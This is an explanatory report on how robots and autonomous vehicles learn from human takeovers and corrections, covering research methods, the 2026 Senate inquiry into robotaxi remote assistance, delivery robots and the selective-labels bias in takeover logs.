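This method can trace a failure to an earlier cause. A robot may struggle to lock the filter holder into an espresso machine because it gripped the holder at a bad angle, and Amin and colleagues want the label to penalise the grip rather than the struggle. The robot's steps before a takeover get a negative label only if the value function registers a loss, not simply because a person took over. If the person then turns the attempt into a success, the mistake may look like little more than a delay.

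#### What corrections and practice each contribute

According to the researchers, corrections repair large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would be unlikely to find alone, while autonomous attempts improve finer points such as speed. They acknowledge that labelling every correction as positive assumes the corrections are good, although taking over disrupts the task and even experts' corrections vary in quality. They collected no corrections for T-shirts and shorts because operators found it hard to provide useful ones as the robot approached their own speed.

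The largest gains came on tasks with many corrections, but the tasks differ too much to show what the corrections added. Throughput more than doubled and failures roughly halved for making espresso and for folding a wide range of laundry. The espresso data had 414 autonomous episodes and 429 with corrections, and the laundry data had 450 and 287. Throughput rose less for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot had only its own attempts to learn from, but success on that task was already close to its maximum.

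The paper does not include a direct test, which would remove the corrections and keep everything else. The version for a July 2026 conference reports the reverse test, in which a model trained on demonstrations and corrections but no autonomous attempts did worse than the full model at folding T-shirts and shorts. This is evidence that practice helps, but it is unclear which corrections the reduced model used, because the appendix to the November 2025 version reports none for this task. The researchers say that the relative value of corrections and practice depends on the task and that using both generally works best.

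In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text of the November 2025 version says that this required no intervention data, but its appendix lists 658 correction episodes and about 1,000 autonomous ones for the same test. The conference version still attributes the result to autonomous data alone. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, the 97% is weak evidence that a robot can overcome a fault without human corrections.

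The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, by Luo and colleagues, reports that extra data from autonomous practice often brings modest gains that level off, and that performance can even fall.

### Late reactions and hesitant starts

People react late, so the moment of a takeover doesn't reliably show when the mistake began. Sirius ignores the robot's last steps before each takeover, whereas *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) uses the takeover to estimate when the mistake happened.

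Their company, Chef Robotics, has a two-armed robot that makes sandwiches from six ingredients in a fixed order. ValueFormer is a small network that watches the robot and estimates both its progress and the probability that it is making a mistake. To train the mistake detector, the researchers convert each recorded takeover into labels:

| Time relative to the start of the takeover | Label |
|---|---|
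| More than 5 seconds before | No mistake |
| 5 to 1.5 seconds before | Left out of training |
| 1.5 seconds before to 3 seconds after | Mistake |
| More than 3 seconds after | No mistake |

The second row has a gap because some mistakes have already begun by then and others have not, so either label would often be wrong. The target for the progress estimate changes more gradually. It falls before the takeover, stays low until halfway through it, and recovers by the time the person lets go.

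The researchers compared a detector that learned from hand-marked mistakes with one that also learned from takeovers. Their takeover data covered 333 takeovers in 134 attempts, and they kept 24 of those attempts for testing. With the detectors set to raise false alarms on 5% of normal frames, the share of mistakes detected before the operator took over rose from 35% to 95%, and the median warning time doubled to 2.4 seconds. Average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks mistakes above normal frames and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.38 to 0.82.

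The test data also came from takeovers, so average precision measures agreement with the operator. A mistake that the operator never noticed counts as normal behaviour. The choice of 1.5 seconds appears less important, because the takeover data helped just as clearly in runs with a 2-second shift. Sa and colleagues report that ValueFormer's predictions trail the true failure by several seconds. If its alerts are late and still come 2.4 seconds before the operator acts, many mistakes probably begin well before their labelled start.

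Better labels might also improve the robot's policy. As a control, the researchers trained a policy with IWR, which keeps the robot's steps from just before a takeover. Two other policies used ValueFormer to remove the robot's bad steps or give them less weight. The control completed 14 of 20 sandwiches and each of the others completed 17, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.45). Four times, the control also picked up an ingredient it had already placed. Neither ValueFormer policy did this, nor did the policy from before any takeover training, so the fault may have come from how the control learned from takeovers.

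#### When the correction starts badly

The start of a takeover can be as troublesome as the moments before it. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, studies a humanoid robot with dexterous hands that an operator controls using motion capture and a virtual-reality headset. The robot pauses while the operator matches its pose, but the match is never perfect, and the operator cannot feel what the robot touches. Even skilled operators begin by hesitating, pulling the hand back or continuing from a position that is about to fail. This adaptation stage ends when the operator starts to make real progress.

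Imitating such takeovers taught the robot to hesitate and hurt its performance. HG-DAgger did worse than the policy trained on demonstrations alone, both at erasing a whiteboard and at putting bread in a toaster.

*ROVE* therefore does not automatically credit the person's steps. Like Recap, it subtracts one point per step and trains a value function, but after a takeover it also subtracts 500 points at the end of the adaptation stage. The robot's failing steps and the operator's hesitation come before this penalty, so they get low values, while the recovery that follows does not.

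ValueFormer dates the failure before the takeover because it marks when the robot went wrong. *ROVE* uses its penalty to separate behaviour to avoid from behaviour to learn, and places it after the takeover begins because some of the behaviour to avoid is the operator's. In one comparison on the whiteboard task, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success from 65% to 50%, a difference of three successes with 20 trials per policy.

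The value function is also deliberately optimistic. If the same situation sometimes leads to a clumsy rescue and sometimes to a clean one, an ordinary average falls between the two. *ROVE* instead multiplies each squared error by τ when the outcome was better than predicted and by 1 − τ when it was worse. With τ at 0.9, for example, an outcome above the prediction counts nine times as much as one the same distance below it, so the estimate moves towards the best recoveries in the data. Videos of people doing the task add more examples of recovery. The policy then learns to favour the 30% of actions with the highest advantage, whether the robot or the person took them.

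Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task. *ROVE* also did better on average than a version of Recap that trained on the same robot data and labelled everything after the adaptation stage as positive. The two also used different value functions, so it is unclear how much the stricter treatment of corrections contributed.

### When software does the intervening

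All these methods still need somebody to steer. *UniIntervene++*, which appeared earlier as an example of a robot that learned nothing without help, keeps HIL-SERL's learning method but hands most of the intervening to a program. At each decision point, a scheduler chooses between three controllers:

- the policy that is being trained
- a controller that moves the arm back towards a successful human demonstration
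- a scripted controller that combines movements and gripper actions for the task, using estimates of where the objects are

The scheduler also learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the task reward minus a penalty for each use of the second or third controller and for long stretches of control, so it should call for help only when the benefit outweighs the penalty. An assistant that works well could leave the policy with no chance to practise, so the system makes the policy act alone at regular intervals. It lengthens these periods if the policy keeps up with the human demonstration and stays close to the demonstrated path. Steps from the automated assistants enter both of HIL-SERL's buffers, as human corrections do.

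The researchers compared the two systems on five tasks. "Human control" is the share of training steps that a person steered.

| Task | HIL-SERL: success | HIL-SERL: human control | UniIntervene++: success | UniIntervene++: human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ring | 83.33% | 39.15% | 88.33% | 0.30% |
| Inserting a tube | 85.00% | 39.65% | 91.67% | 2.58% |
| Inserting a USB plug | 90.00% | 51.68% | 96.67% | 0.96% |
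| Wiping a whiteboard | 85.00% | 63.11% | 86.67% | 0.01% |
| Folding a towel | 75.00% | 76.57% | 85.00% | 0.00% |
| Average | 83.67% | 54.03% | 89.67% | 0.77% |

Training for the USB task took about 29 minutes, and a person steered for 0.96% of that time, or 17 seconds. At HIL-SERL's rate, a person would steer for 15 minutes in a run of the same length.

The robot needed about as much help as in HIL-SERL. Automated and human assistance together took up 56% of training steps, compared with the 54% that people supplied in HIL-SERL. Assistance declined during training. On the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%. So the policy became more independent, but the main effect of *UniIntervene++* was to replace some human help with automated help.

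Much of the human work now comes before training starts, when somebody has to record the demonstrations and provide a scripted controller that suits the task. Without that controller, success fell to zero. The learned scheduler mattered less. Choosing between the controllers at random, with fixed probabilities, still gave 75% success on the ring task and 80% on the towel task, compared with 88% and 85% with the scheduler. A new task would presumably need human corrections again if nobody could write a usable script for it.

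An intervention also means something different when the scheduler makes it. In RLIF, a takeover is evidence because a person watched the robot and judged that it was failing. The scheduler switches controllers based on its own estimate of future reward. If that estimate doesn't account for a kind of error, the log will contain no human objection to it.

A person also remains responsible for safety and can override the robot at any time. Most takeovers occurred early in training, when the policy was most likely to do something unsafe. The 0.77% includes only the steps when this person was steering, not the time they spent watching, which may be the whole session.

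## How much deployed systems are known to depend on human help

Researchers who train robots on human corrections usually report how many they used, but companies that run driverless cars and delivery robots commercially rarely do. Outsiders therefore have to infer how much these machines depend on people to operate and to improve. A system depends on people to operate if it could not finish its work without someone answering its requests. It depends on them to improve if later versions would stop getting better once developers left people's actions out of the training data.

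A system can rely on human help while it runs without learning from that help, and it can also learn from people without needing their help to run. A driverless car might request advice every few miles while its developer discards the answers. The coding tool Cursor can write a suggestion without anyone correcting it, but its developer trains on how users respond, as a later section explains. The π\*0.6 robots described earlier relied on people in both ways. People reset their scenes and, for some tasks, corrected the robots' actions.

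Deployed systems also depend on human help to different degrees while operating. A car that pulls over when nobody answers its request for help can avoid a crash on its own, but it still hasn't taken its passenger to the destination. When companies say their vehicles are safe without remote staff, they are claiming only that the vehicles can avoid crashes, not that they can complete every trip.

### The 2026 Senate inquiry

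On February 3, 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent a letter with 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and to six developers of driverless passenger vehicles: May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In one, he asked how often remote sessions occur, for example per vehicle-mile or per trip, and in what proportion of them human input changes the vehicle's driving plan.

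The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that none of the seven companies gave a rate, even after his staff followed up. The companies' published replies, including Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, differ in the reasons they give and in what they disclose about the records of each session.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Reason for giving no rate | Stated use of the records |
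|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise a truck that requests help | Frequency "varies"; operational details are proprietary | Product enhancements, policy updates, safety analysis |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | Figures change fast, are not comparable and are confidential | Reviewing and coaching staff, incident analysis |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another path | None stated | Safety analysis, possible training data |
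| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Security, privacy and confidentiality | Safety analysis, "continuous improvement" |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, rarely, drive at low speed | Trade secrets | Weekly audits of selected sessions, incident review |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | The raw number is "not material"; the data are trade secrets | Audits, incident reporting, staff training |
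| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | None stated | Review or audit if necessary |

#### The reasons for withholding a rate

Waymo gave the fullest explanation. In its reply, it confirmed that it tracks requests by city, time of day and mileage to plan staffing, and that requests per mile have fallen as the driving system has improved. But it called the raw number of requests "not material" to understanding the system's performance, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers.

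This argument has some merit, since a car that sends a question as a precaution and drives on without waiting does not depend on the answer. But Markey had also asked how often human input changed the driving plan. That proportion would separate the precautionary requests from those that mattered, and Waymo withheld it too. The company also argues that the requested data would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress. If so, the public could presumably learn something about performance from the data as well.

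May Mobility objects that its rate changes continually and that, without a standard definition, companies' figures "aren't comparable and could be misleading." The lack of a standard does make comparison difficult. Waymo's remote tasks, for example, range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and a company that counted only the second kind would look more independent than one that counted both. This is a reason not to rank companies against each other, but each company could still publish its own rate every quarter under a fixed definition.

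The other replies give less information. Nuro argued that a detailed public answer could create security vulnerabilities. Tesla skipped the question about frequency but answered the ones around it, and cited trade secrets at the end of its reply. Motional and Zoox sent general letters that do not address frequency.

The companies' silence does not show that the rates are high. A company with a low rate could advertise it, but might also prefer to hide from competitors how cheaply it runs its fleet. In one passage, Markey's office makes its claim conditional, arguing that the cars rely heavily on people "to the extent that" staff help them frequently. State disengagement reports, the subject of a later section, don't supply the missing rates either, because a car that receives remote advice normally stays in autonomous mode and there is no disengagement to report.

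#### What the replies do establish

All seven companies employ people to help vehicles that get stuck or can't determine what to do, so the vehicles clearly depend on human help to some degree in operation. All seven also say that a vehicle would not follow dangerous advice. The senator's office doubts this because a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent's mistake, which a later section covers.

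The replies also describe what happens when help does not come. An Aurora truck is designed to pull safely off the freeway. A Motional car that remote staff cannot get moving stays where it is, and the company may send someone to it. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available to riders. The size of its service can therefore depend on how many remote staff are available, even if each car could stop safely without them.

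Tesla is the only one of the seven that permits remote driving in service. As a last resort, an operator can take direct control of a stopped or nearly stopped car and move it at up to 10 mph, for instance out of a dangerous position. Waymo has built a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but says nobody has used it outside training.

The office found that Waymo is the only company with remote staff overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where it requires a local driver's licence but not a US one. The office also found that connection delays vary between companies. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Nuro's figure is 200 milliseconds, and May Mobility's is usually 100 to 140 but can reach 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

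Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit on delay for remote advice. That limit is probably higher, because the vehicle keeps handling the traffic while it waits. At Waymo, an answer takes "a matter of seconds", and the agent must spend most of that time looking at the scene and responding.

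After the replies arrived, Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance and began work on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### What happens to the answers

The replies contain less information about whether these companies need remote help in order to improve. Motional is the clearest, and says that path plans reviewed by its staff, together with the vehicle's own data about the scene, "can become high-confidence training data" and so reduce the need for help. When a Motional car meets something unusual, it stops and sends a proposed plan to a remote agent, who approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. A suggested path gives a model more to learn from than an approval does.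 But Motional says only that the plans "can become" training data, which leaves unclear how many it has trained on and what they contributed.

Motional also provides the only numerical trend in the replies. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. After the company improved lane changes and other avoidance skills, that share fell to about 6%. Because these figures are percentages, the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

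Suppose Motional's cars made 1,000 requests over some distance in 2022, 900 of them about stationary obstacles. If the number of other requests stayed at 100, obstacle requests must have fallen to about six for their share to reach 6%. The total would then be about 106, a drop of almost 90%. If obstacle requests instead stayed at 900 while the cars took on harder routes, the total would have grown to 15,000. Motional attributes the change to better driving, which is closer to the first case, but the percentages alone are not enough to confirm it.

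Aurora records each session from the moment a specialist opens the software, and reviews the recordings for "product enhancements." That could mean training a model on the specialist's answers, or it could mean that engineers see in the recordings that trucks struggle with a certain kind of road closure, then write or train a fix using other data. In the second case, the specialist's help only reveals the problem, and a search of the truck's logs for unexplained stops might have revealed it too. Nuro's phrase "continuous improvement" is equally broad.

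When May Mobility and Waymo mention training in this context, they mean training their staff. May Mobility coaches agents with simulations of sessions they could have handled better. It keeps the agent's proposals in the vehicle's log but not the raw data streamed to the agent. Waymo trains new agents on playbacks of recorded events. Tesla's audits check whether operators took the right action. Any of these companies may also train their driving systems on their staff's answers, but the companies' replies do not show that they do.

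### A ceiling from Waymo's staffing

Waymo's staffing puts a rough limit on how much help its cars could receive. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reported that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time. Its fleet of 3,000 vehicles was driving over four million miles and providing over 400,000 rides a week.

Two further numbers are needed, and both are assumptions. Let agents spend half their time on requests, and let each request take 30 seconds. Waymo has published neither figure, although it says that an interaction typically lasts only seconds. A week has 168 hours, so

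70 agents × 168 hours = 11,760 agent-hours

11,760 × 0.5 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 30 seconds = 705,600 requests

4,000,000 miles ÷ 705,600 requests ≈ 5.7 miles per request

Under these assumptions, the agents could answer at most about one request for every 5.7 miles of driving, or 1.8 per ride. This is a ceiling on what the staff could handle and not an estimate of what they did handle. The true rate could be far lower, since a company needs spare agents for busy periods, and some of the 70 belong to the team that deals with collisions and towing. The ceiling also moves a great deal with the assumptions:

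| Time per request | Agents busy a quarter of the time | Agents busy half the time | Agents busy all the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.8 miles | 1.9 miles | 0.9 miles |
| 30 seconds | 11.3 miles | 5.7 miles | 2.8 miles |
| 2 minutes | 45.4 miles | 22.7 miles | 11.3 miles |

The calculation applies only to requests that a person answers. Cars could send many more, because Waymo says that most requests resolve themselves first.

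The same figures do rule out the suspicion that people are secretly driving the cars. If we also assume that the fleet averages 15 mph, four million miles take about 267,000 hours of driving. The agents supply 11,760 hours. Even if they never paused, and each attended to one car at a time, they could cover only about 4% of the driving.

### Delivery robots

Delivery robot companies have published somewhat more. Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery platform Baemin, has used robots to deliver orders from a shop in Seoul's Gangnam District since February 2025. No staff accompany the robots, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *B Mart Orders Delivered by Robots* when the service began. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, gives the company's figures for the period since then:

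| | At launch | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 4 | More than 20 |
| Autonomous distance per month | 56 km | More than 7,000 km |
| Robots per remote operator | 2 or 3 | More than 20 |
| Remote interventions per delivery | Not published | About one-eighth of the initial level |

The 99.2% in the headline is a share of distance, not of journeys, as both the article and Lim (2026), in *Baemin's delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*, make clear. If 99.2% of journeys needed no help, a person would step in on eight deliveries in a thousand. But on a 2.5 km delivery, 0.8% of the distance is 20 metres, about the width of a large road, so a robot could need help crossing one road on every delivery and still reach 99.2%. The number of interventions per delivery would show how often robots need help, but the company has published only how much that number fell.

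People appear to be helping Woowa's robots more in total, even though each delivery needs less help. Monthly distance grew about 125-fold and the average distance per order rose by 17%, so the number of deliveries grew roughly 107-fold. If each delivery now needs an eighth as many interventions, the monthly total is about 13 times what it was at launch. This is only approximate, because the launch month may have been incomplete and the 17% dates from a month later, but it suggests that Woowa is collecting more examples of human help than at launch.

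Part of the fall may also come from a change in how people supervise. Lee reports that the company credits its gains to a new monitoring system. Operators used to watch every robot continuously, and now the system assigns them a task only when it determines that a robot needs help. Operators who wait for an alert can no longer step in on a hunch or out of caution, so interventions per delivery could fall even if the robots' driving didn't improve.

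The evidence that the robots learn from the interventions is suggestive but indirect. Kim Byung-oh, who heads Woowa's robotics laboratory, says that the company used data from daily deliveries to transfer decisions "once made by people to the system." In an August interview with the Korean news site iNews24 (전 (2026), *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*), Kim said the company is still trying to reduce the last 1% of driving that the robots do not do themselves. Woowa used to buy its robots from a Chinese manufacturer and had to wait a long time for changes. It now builds its own, so it can apply data from the street immediately and develop a new model in about six months instead of a year. Kim did not say whether those data include operators' actions.

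The US company Serve Robotics has also reported a relative improvement. Its new driving model replaces hand-written navigation rules with a single policy learned from camera and laser-scanner data. In the early rollout, supervisor interventions fell by a third and the robots moved more than 50% faster in difficult, crowded places, according to Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*. Rojas is relaying a company announcement secondhand and is not always careful. According to the headline, staff steer the Seoul robots through "every crosswalk," but the Korean report it draws on does not support this.

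A fall of one-third could mean going from three interventions per delivery to two, or from three per hundred deliveries to two per hundred. *serve robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot*, a btw.media analysis that predates the announcement, found no published rate of remote assistance for Serve's commercial deliveries. It also explains that if robots often need help at intersections or construction sites, each supervisor can cover fewer of them and the savings on labour shrink.

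Diligent Robotics (2026), a Serve subsidiary that makes hospital robots, advertises a "learning flywheel" that learns from the fleet's experience and improves "with every deployment." That experience might be successful trips through hospital corridors, staff freeing a stuck robot, or both, so the claim is no evidence for or against dependence on takeovers.

### Tesla's fleet

Tesla's driver-assistance system in customers' cars, sold as Full Self-Driving, requires the person in the driver's seat to supervise it constantly. Tesla's robotaxi service, which began in Austin in June 2025, instead has remote staff who respond when a car or rider requests help.

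The better-known example of training on human takeovers uses data from customers' cars. In a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company receives a signal when a driver takes over from Autopilot, its driver-assistance system at the time. He said Tesla then tries to work out whether the driver took over for convenience or because the system was failing. Musk said Tesla also uses drives through an intersection in which nobody intervened as examples of the right path.

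In this account, takeovers help Tesla find useful recordings among millions of uneventful miles, and Tesla treats the absence of a takeover as approval. Takeovers are therefore part of Tesla's learning process, but the account does not show how much of the improvement came from them. Tesla's customers also produce a vast amount of ordinary driving data, and the company has rebuilt its software since 2019. Measuring the contribution of takeovers would require applying the removal test described earlier to the recordings they flagged.

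Tesla has published how far its robotaxis have driven, but not how much human help they needed over that distance. In July 2026, its head of AI reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). A car that got stuck and waited for a remote operator to choose a new path would add to the miles without adding an incident. The figure is therefore about safety and gives little information about either kind of dependence.

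### Just Walk Out

An earlier dispute about shops shows how easily people confuse the two kinds of dependence. Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and shelf sensors to work out what customers have taken, so they can leave without going through a checkout. In April 2024, the news site The Information reported that about 1,000 people in India were reviewing and labelling video from the shops, and that about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022 had required human review. Many readers concluded that remote workers were really doing the cashier's job.

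Amazon called the account inaccurate. It said the reviewers' main job was to label footage to improve the system, and they confirmed purchases only in a small minority of visits, when the system could not decide by itself.

The reported 70% and Amazon's "small minority" may not measure the same thing. A person who checks a receipt before the customer is charged is helping to run the shop, while a person who labels video of the same visit a week later is producing training data that the shop didn't need to operate that day. Amazon did not publish the share of receipts that waited for a human decision, which is the figure needed to settle the dispute.

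### Improvement without takeovers

Deployed systems also improve without anyone stepping in, for example by learning from ordinary driving, in which a person drives from the start. NVIDIA trained the driving model Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of selected recordings, according to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026). KE:SAI released a small camera-based model that trains in under a day on a single machine with eight processors. In a driving simulator, it outperformed both Alpamayo 1 and that model's successor.

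A run that short leaves no time for rounds of deployment and correction. KE:SAI instead changed the training procedure to deal with known weaknesses of imitation, such as the "copycat problem," in which a policy learns to repeat its last action because human drivers usually continue what they are doing. The result is good evidence that the faults of copied driving can be remedied without takeovers, but it is weaker evidence about deployed services because the tests were benchmarks, and a car that scores well on those may still get stuck behind a delivery van.

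The British company Wayve makes a similar case on real roads. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in the company, says that Wayve's system has driven in more than 500 cities without being adjusted for each one, after training on data from over 70 countries. Broad data seem to have replaced local correction in preparing for a new city. But the claim doesn't include how often the person in the car took over, so it doesn't show how well the system drives unaided. Training on recordings of ordinary driving also relies on human work.

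Robots can also collect useful data by themselves. In Seoul, Woowa's robots record construction work and road conditions during deliveries, and a system uses the recordings to update their navigation maps. A robot whose map shows a closed pavement can avoid getting stuck there, so the updates may account for some of the fall in interventions that might otherwise be attributed to learning from operators.

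Automatic checks can replace human judgement when success is easy to measure. Luo and colleagues' survey describes robots that learned to grasp from tens of thousands of real attempts, using the physical outcome of each as the training signal. If a gripper closes on nothing, it has failed, and no person needs to judge the attempt. But Luo and colleagues warn that a check can miss what it does not sense, and training then reinforces the mistake. A robot that crushes a box of eggs but keeps hold of it would count as successful. Checks on driving have the same weakness. Sensors can detect a collision, but a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance while it waits for advice may register nothing unusual.

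A robot can also practise in simulation, including in a model of the world learned from its own experience. Luo and colleagues use the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp to show when this is enough. If the arm mistakes a light touch for a firm hold, developers can correct the model with data from the arm's own contacts, then let the arm practise in it. If the arm once recovered from the failure but kept no record of how, it needs a better memory. A person's correction is most useful if the policy never produces the recovery movement.

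## What is missing from the data because people choose when to step in

A deployment log contains a correction only where someone chose to make one. That person had to notice an error, judge it worth acting on and have time to act. Otherwise, the log shows the machine running without interruption, and if training treats the absence of a takeover as approval, the machine learns the error as good behaviour.

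The conditions multiply:

P(takeover | error) = P(noticed) × P(judged worth acting on, if noticed) × P(in time, if judged worth acting on)

Suppose an operator notices 80% of a robot's errors, decides that 75% of those are worth correcting, and reaches the controls in time for 90% of the ones worth correcting. The log then contains corrections for 54% of the errors. The other 46% tend to be errors that are hard to see, look minor or happen fast, so they are not a random sample.

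Most of the methods described earlier treat uninterrupted steps as acceptable, either by imitating them, as IWR does, or by not penalising them, as RLIF does. HG-DAgger doesn't imitate errors that the person missed, but it has no corrections for them either.

The absence of a takeover is better evidence that a robot made no error when the error would have been easy to see. Suppose 1% of a robot's steps contain a certain kind of error, and people never take over needlessly. If people catch 90% of these errors, a step without a takeover has only a 0.1% chance of containing one. If they catch 10%, the chance is 0.9%, close to the 1% it would be if nobody were watching.

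### Selective labels

When people's decisions determine which cases receive a label, statisticians call it the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a small-loans company that wanted to test whether software could judge applications. The company had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved. If the software would have refused one of these borrowers, the company could check whether that person had defaulted. It could not check the software's decision to approve someone the officers had refused, because that person never received a loan.

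*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as

Y = Z · Y\*

For each step in a takeover log, Y\* could be 1 if the step is an error and 0 if not, and Z could be 1 if the person would step in at such an error and 0 if not. The log records only Y, which is 1 when Y\* and Z are both 1 and 0 otherwise. A recorded 1 is therefore an error that somebody caught, but a 0 can be either a good step or a missed error.

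A robot's missed errors may also never come to light, whereas a lender eventually learns whether an approved borrower repays. For example, a car that passes too close to a cyclist without hitting them leaves the same record as one that passes safely.

### The missing counterfactual

A takeover also hides information about the machine, because nobody can observe what it would have done if the person had waited.

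Developers can partly work out what would have happened without the takeover. D'Amour points out that software, unlike a person, can be retested on past cases. A developer can give the policy the camera images from the moment of the takeover and see which action it would have chosen next. After that action, however, the scene would no longer match the recording. A simulator can continue from there, but its results are only as accurate as its predictions of how objects and other people would have responded.

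Even without a simulator, the log puts bounds on how often the robot would have succeeded unaided. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 deliveries. A person takes over on 50 of them, and the robot succeeds on 940 of the other 950. Without help, it would have succeeded on at least 940 deliveries if it had failed all 50, and at most 990 if it had completed them all. Its unaided success rate is therefore between 94% and 99%, and the width of that range is the share of deliveries with a takeover. D'Amour describes a similar range for lending, whose width is proportional to the share of applicants whom loan officers refused but the software would have accepted.

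D'Amour explains that a randomised trial comparing two groups of human decisions can narrow the range of estimates for the software's performance more than data from either group alone, because each group includes some outcomes missing from the other. A robot company could randomly tell some operators to step in early and others to wait as long as they can without causing damage. Data from the second group would show how often the robot recovers. This is practical for a robot folding laundry, but not for a car approaching a pedestrian.

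### An example with 100 errors

Suppose a robot makes 100 errors in a month, 60 obvious and 40 subtle. People catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. The developer retrains the robot on the log, which removes 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. The robot then does the same amount of work under equally watchful people.

| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
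| Errors before retraining | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Takeovers before retraining | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Missed errors before retraining | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| Errors after retraining | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| Takeovers after retraining | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| Missed errors after retraining | 1.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |

Takeovers fall by 75%, all errors by 52%, and missed errors by only 20%. The robot still makes almost half as many errors as before, but a company that counted only takeovers would conclude that it had become four times as good. The detection rate, or the share of errors at which people step in, falls from 58% to 30% because the remaining errors are harder to see, not because people have become less attentive.

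The gap between these figures comes from the assumption that training mostly fixes the errors people notice. If retraining removed half of the noticed errors and half of the missed ones, takeovers and total errors would also fall by half. That could happen if both kinds of error had the same cause. For example, a robot that misjudges distances may knock over some cups and only brush against others, and corrections for the first mistake could also fix the second.

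Retraining could also make subtle errors more common even as takeovers fall. The log contains 36 uncorrected subtle errors and only four corrected ones, so a policy that imitates uninterrupted steps has nine examples of the mistake for every example of the correction. Giving takeovers extra weight, as IWR does, raises the weight of obvious and subtle corrections by the same factor.

### What prompts people to step in

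In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when people take over. Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 time steps, and a person was in control for about 40,000 of them. For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy and a value function, and used them to score what the robot and the person did.

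In this study, people took over after the robot's estimated progress had levelled off or reversed. The robot's action was about as good at those moments as at others, whereas many simulations assume that people react to a bad action. This suggests that people are likely to miss an error that doesn't slow the robot down. For example, a robot that carries a cup quickly but grips it too loosely appears to be making progress until the cup falls.

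The study's procedure may have contributed to this result, since participants were supposed to step in when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress. They also worked in simulation, where dropping an object has no real consequences. A safety driver who fears a crash may instead react to a single dangerous movement.

The participants' corrections were only moderately better than what the robot was about to do. Depending on the participant, the person's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, compared with about 50% expected by chance. About 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than when they began. After an action during a takeover, the path to the goal was on average an estimated 3.16 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations.

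These scores probably understate the quality of the corrections, because they treat the reference policy as perfect. If that policy grasps an object from the left and a person grasps it from the right, the person's grasp may score badly even if it works. The researchers found such differences between people and the robot's final policy. Still, the logged takeovers evidently aren't expert solutions to the robot's worst mistakes.

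Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections as hints about what to try. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the task reward for every step under human control. Ordinary reinforcement learning would spread that bonus back to the steps before the takeover, so the mistake that prompted the takeover would look valuable. Q-OIL keeps the bonus from spreading by using two value estimates. One uses only the task reward. The other adds the bonus for the current step but takes its forecast of later rewards from the first.

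On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of attempts at putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, while a version without the bonus never succeeded. Humans controlled the robot for 18.1% of training steps with Q-OIL, compared with 25.2% without the bonus. In a simulated comparison with four human supervisors, HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed, so their strong results elsewhere may depend on more practice or different supervision.

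### Takeovers for comfort, preference or caution

People also take over when the machine has made no error. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla users reported switching the system off because they enjoyed driving, found its behaviour frustrating, or felt embarrassed by it in front of other road users. Some did so to test new software, and others because they expected the system to fail.

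Tesla drivers can override the system whenever they are "uncomfortable or uncertain" about what it will do next, according to the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page of the owner's manual. That is sensible safety advice, but it means that a takeover alone does not show that the car was about to do something wrong. If a driver takes the wheel to choose a parking space nearer the shop, a method such as RLIF would teach the car to avoid a good space.

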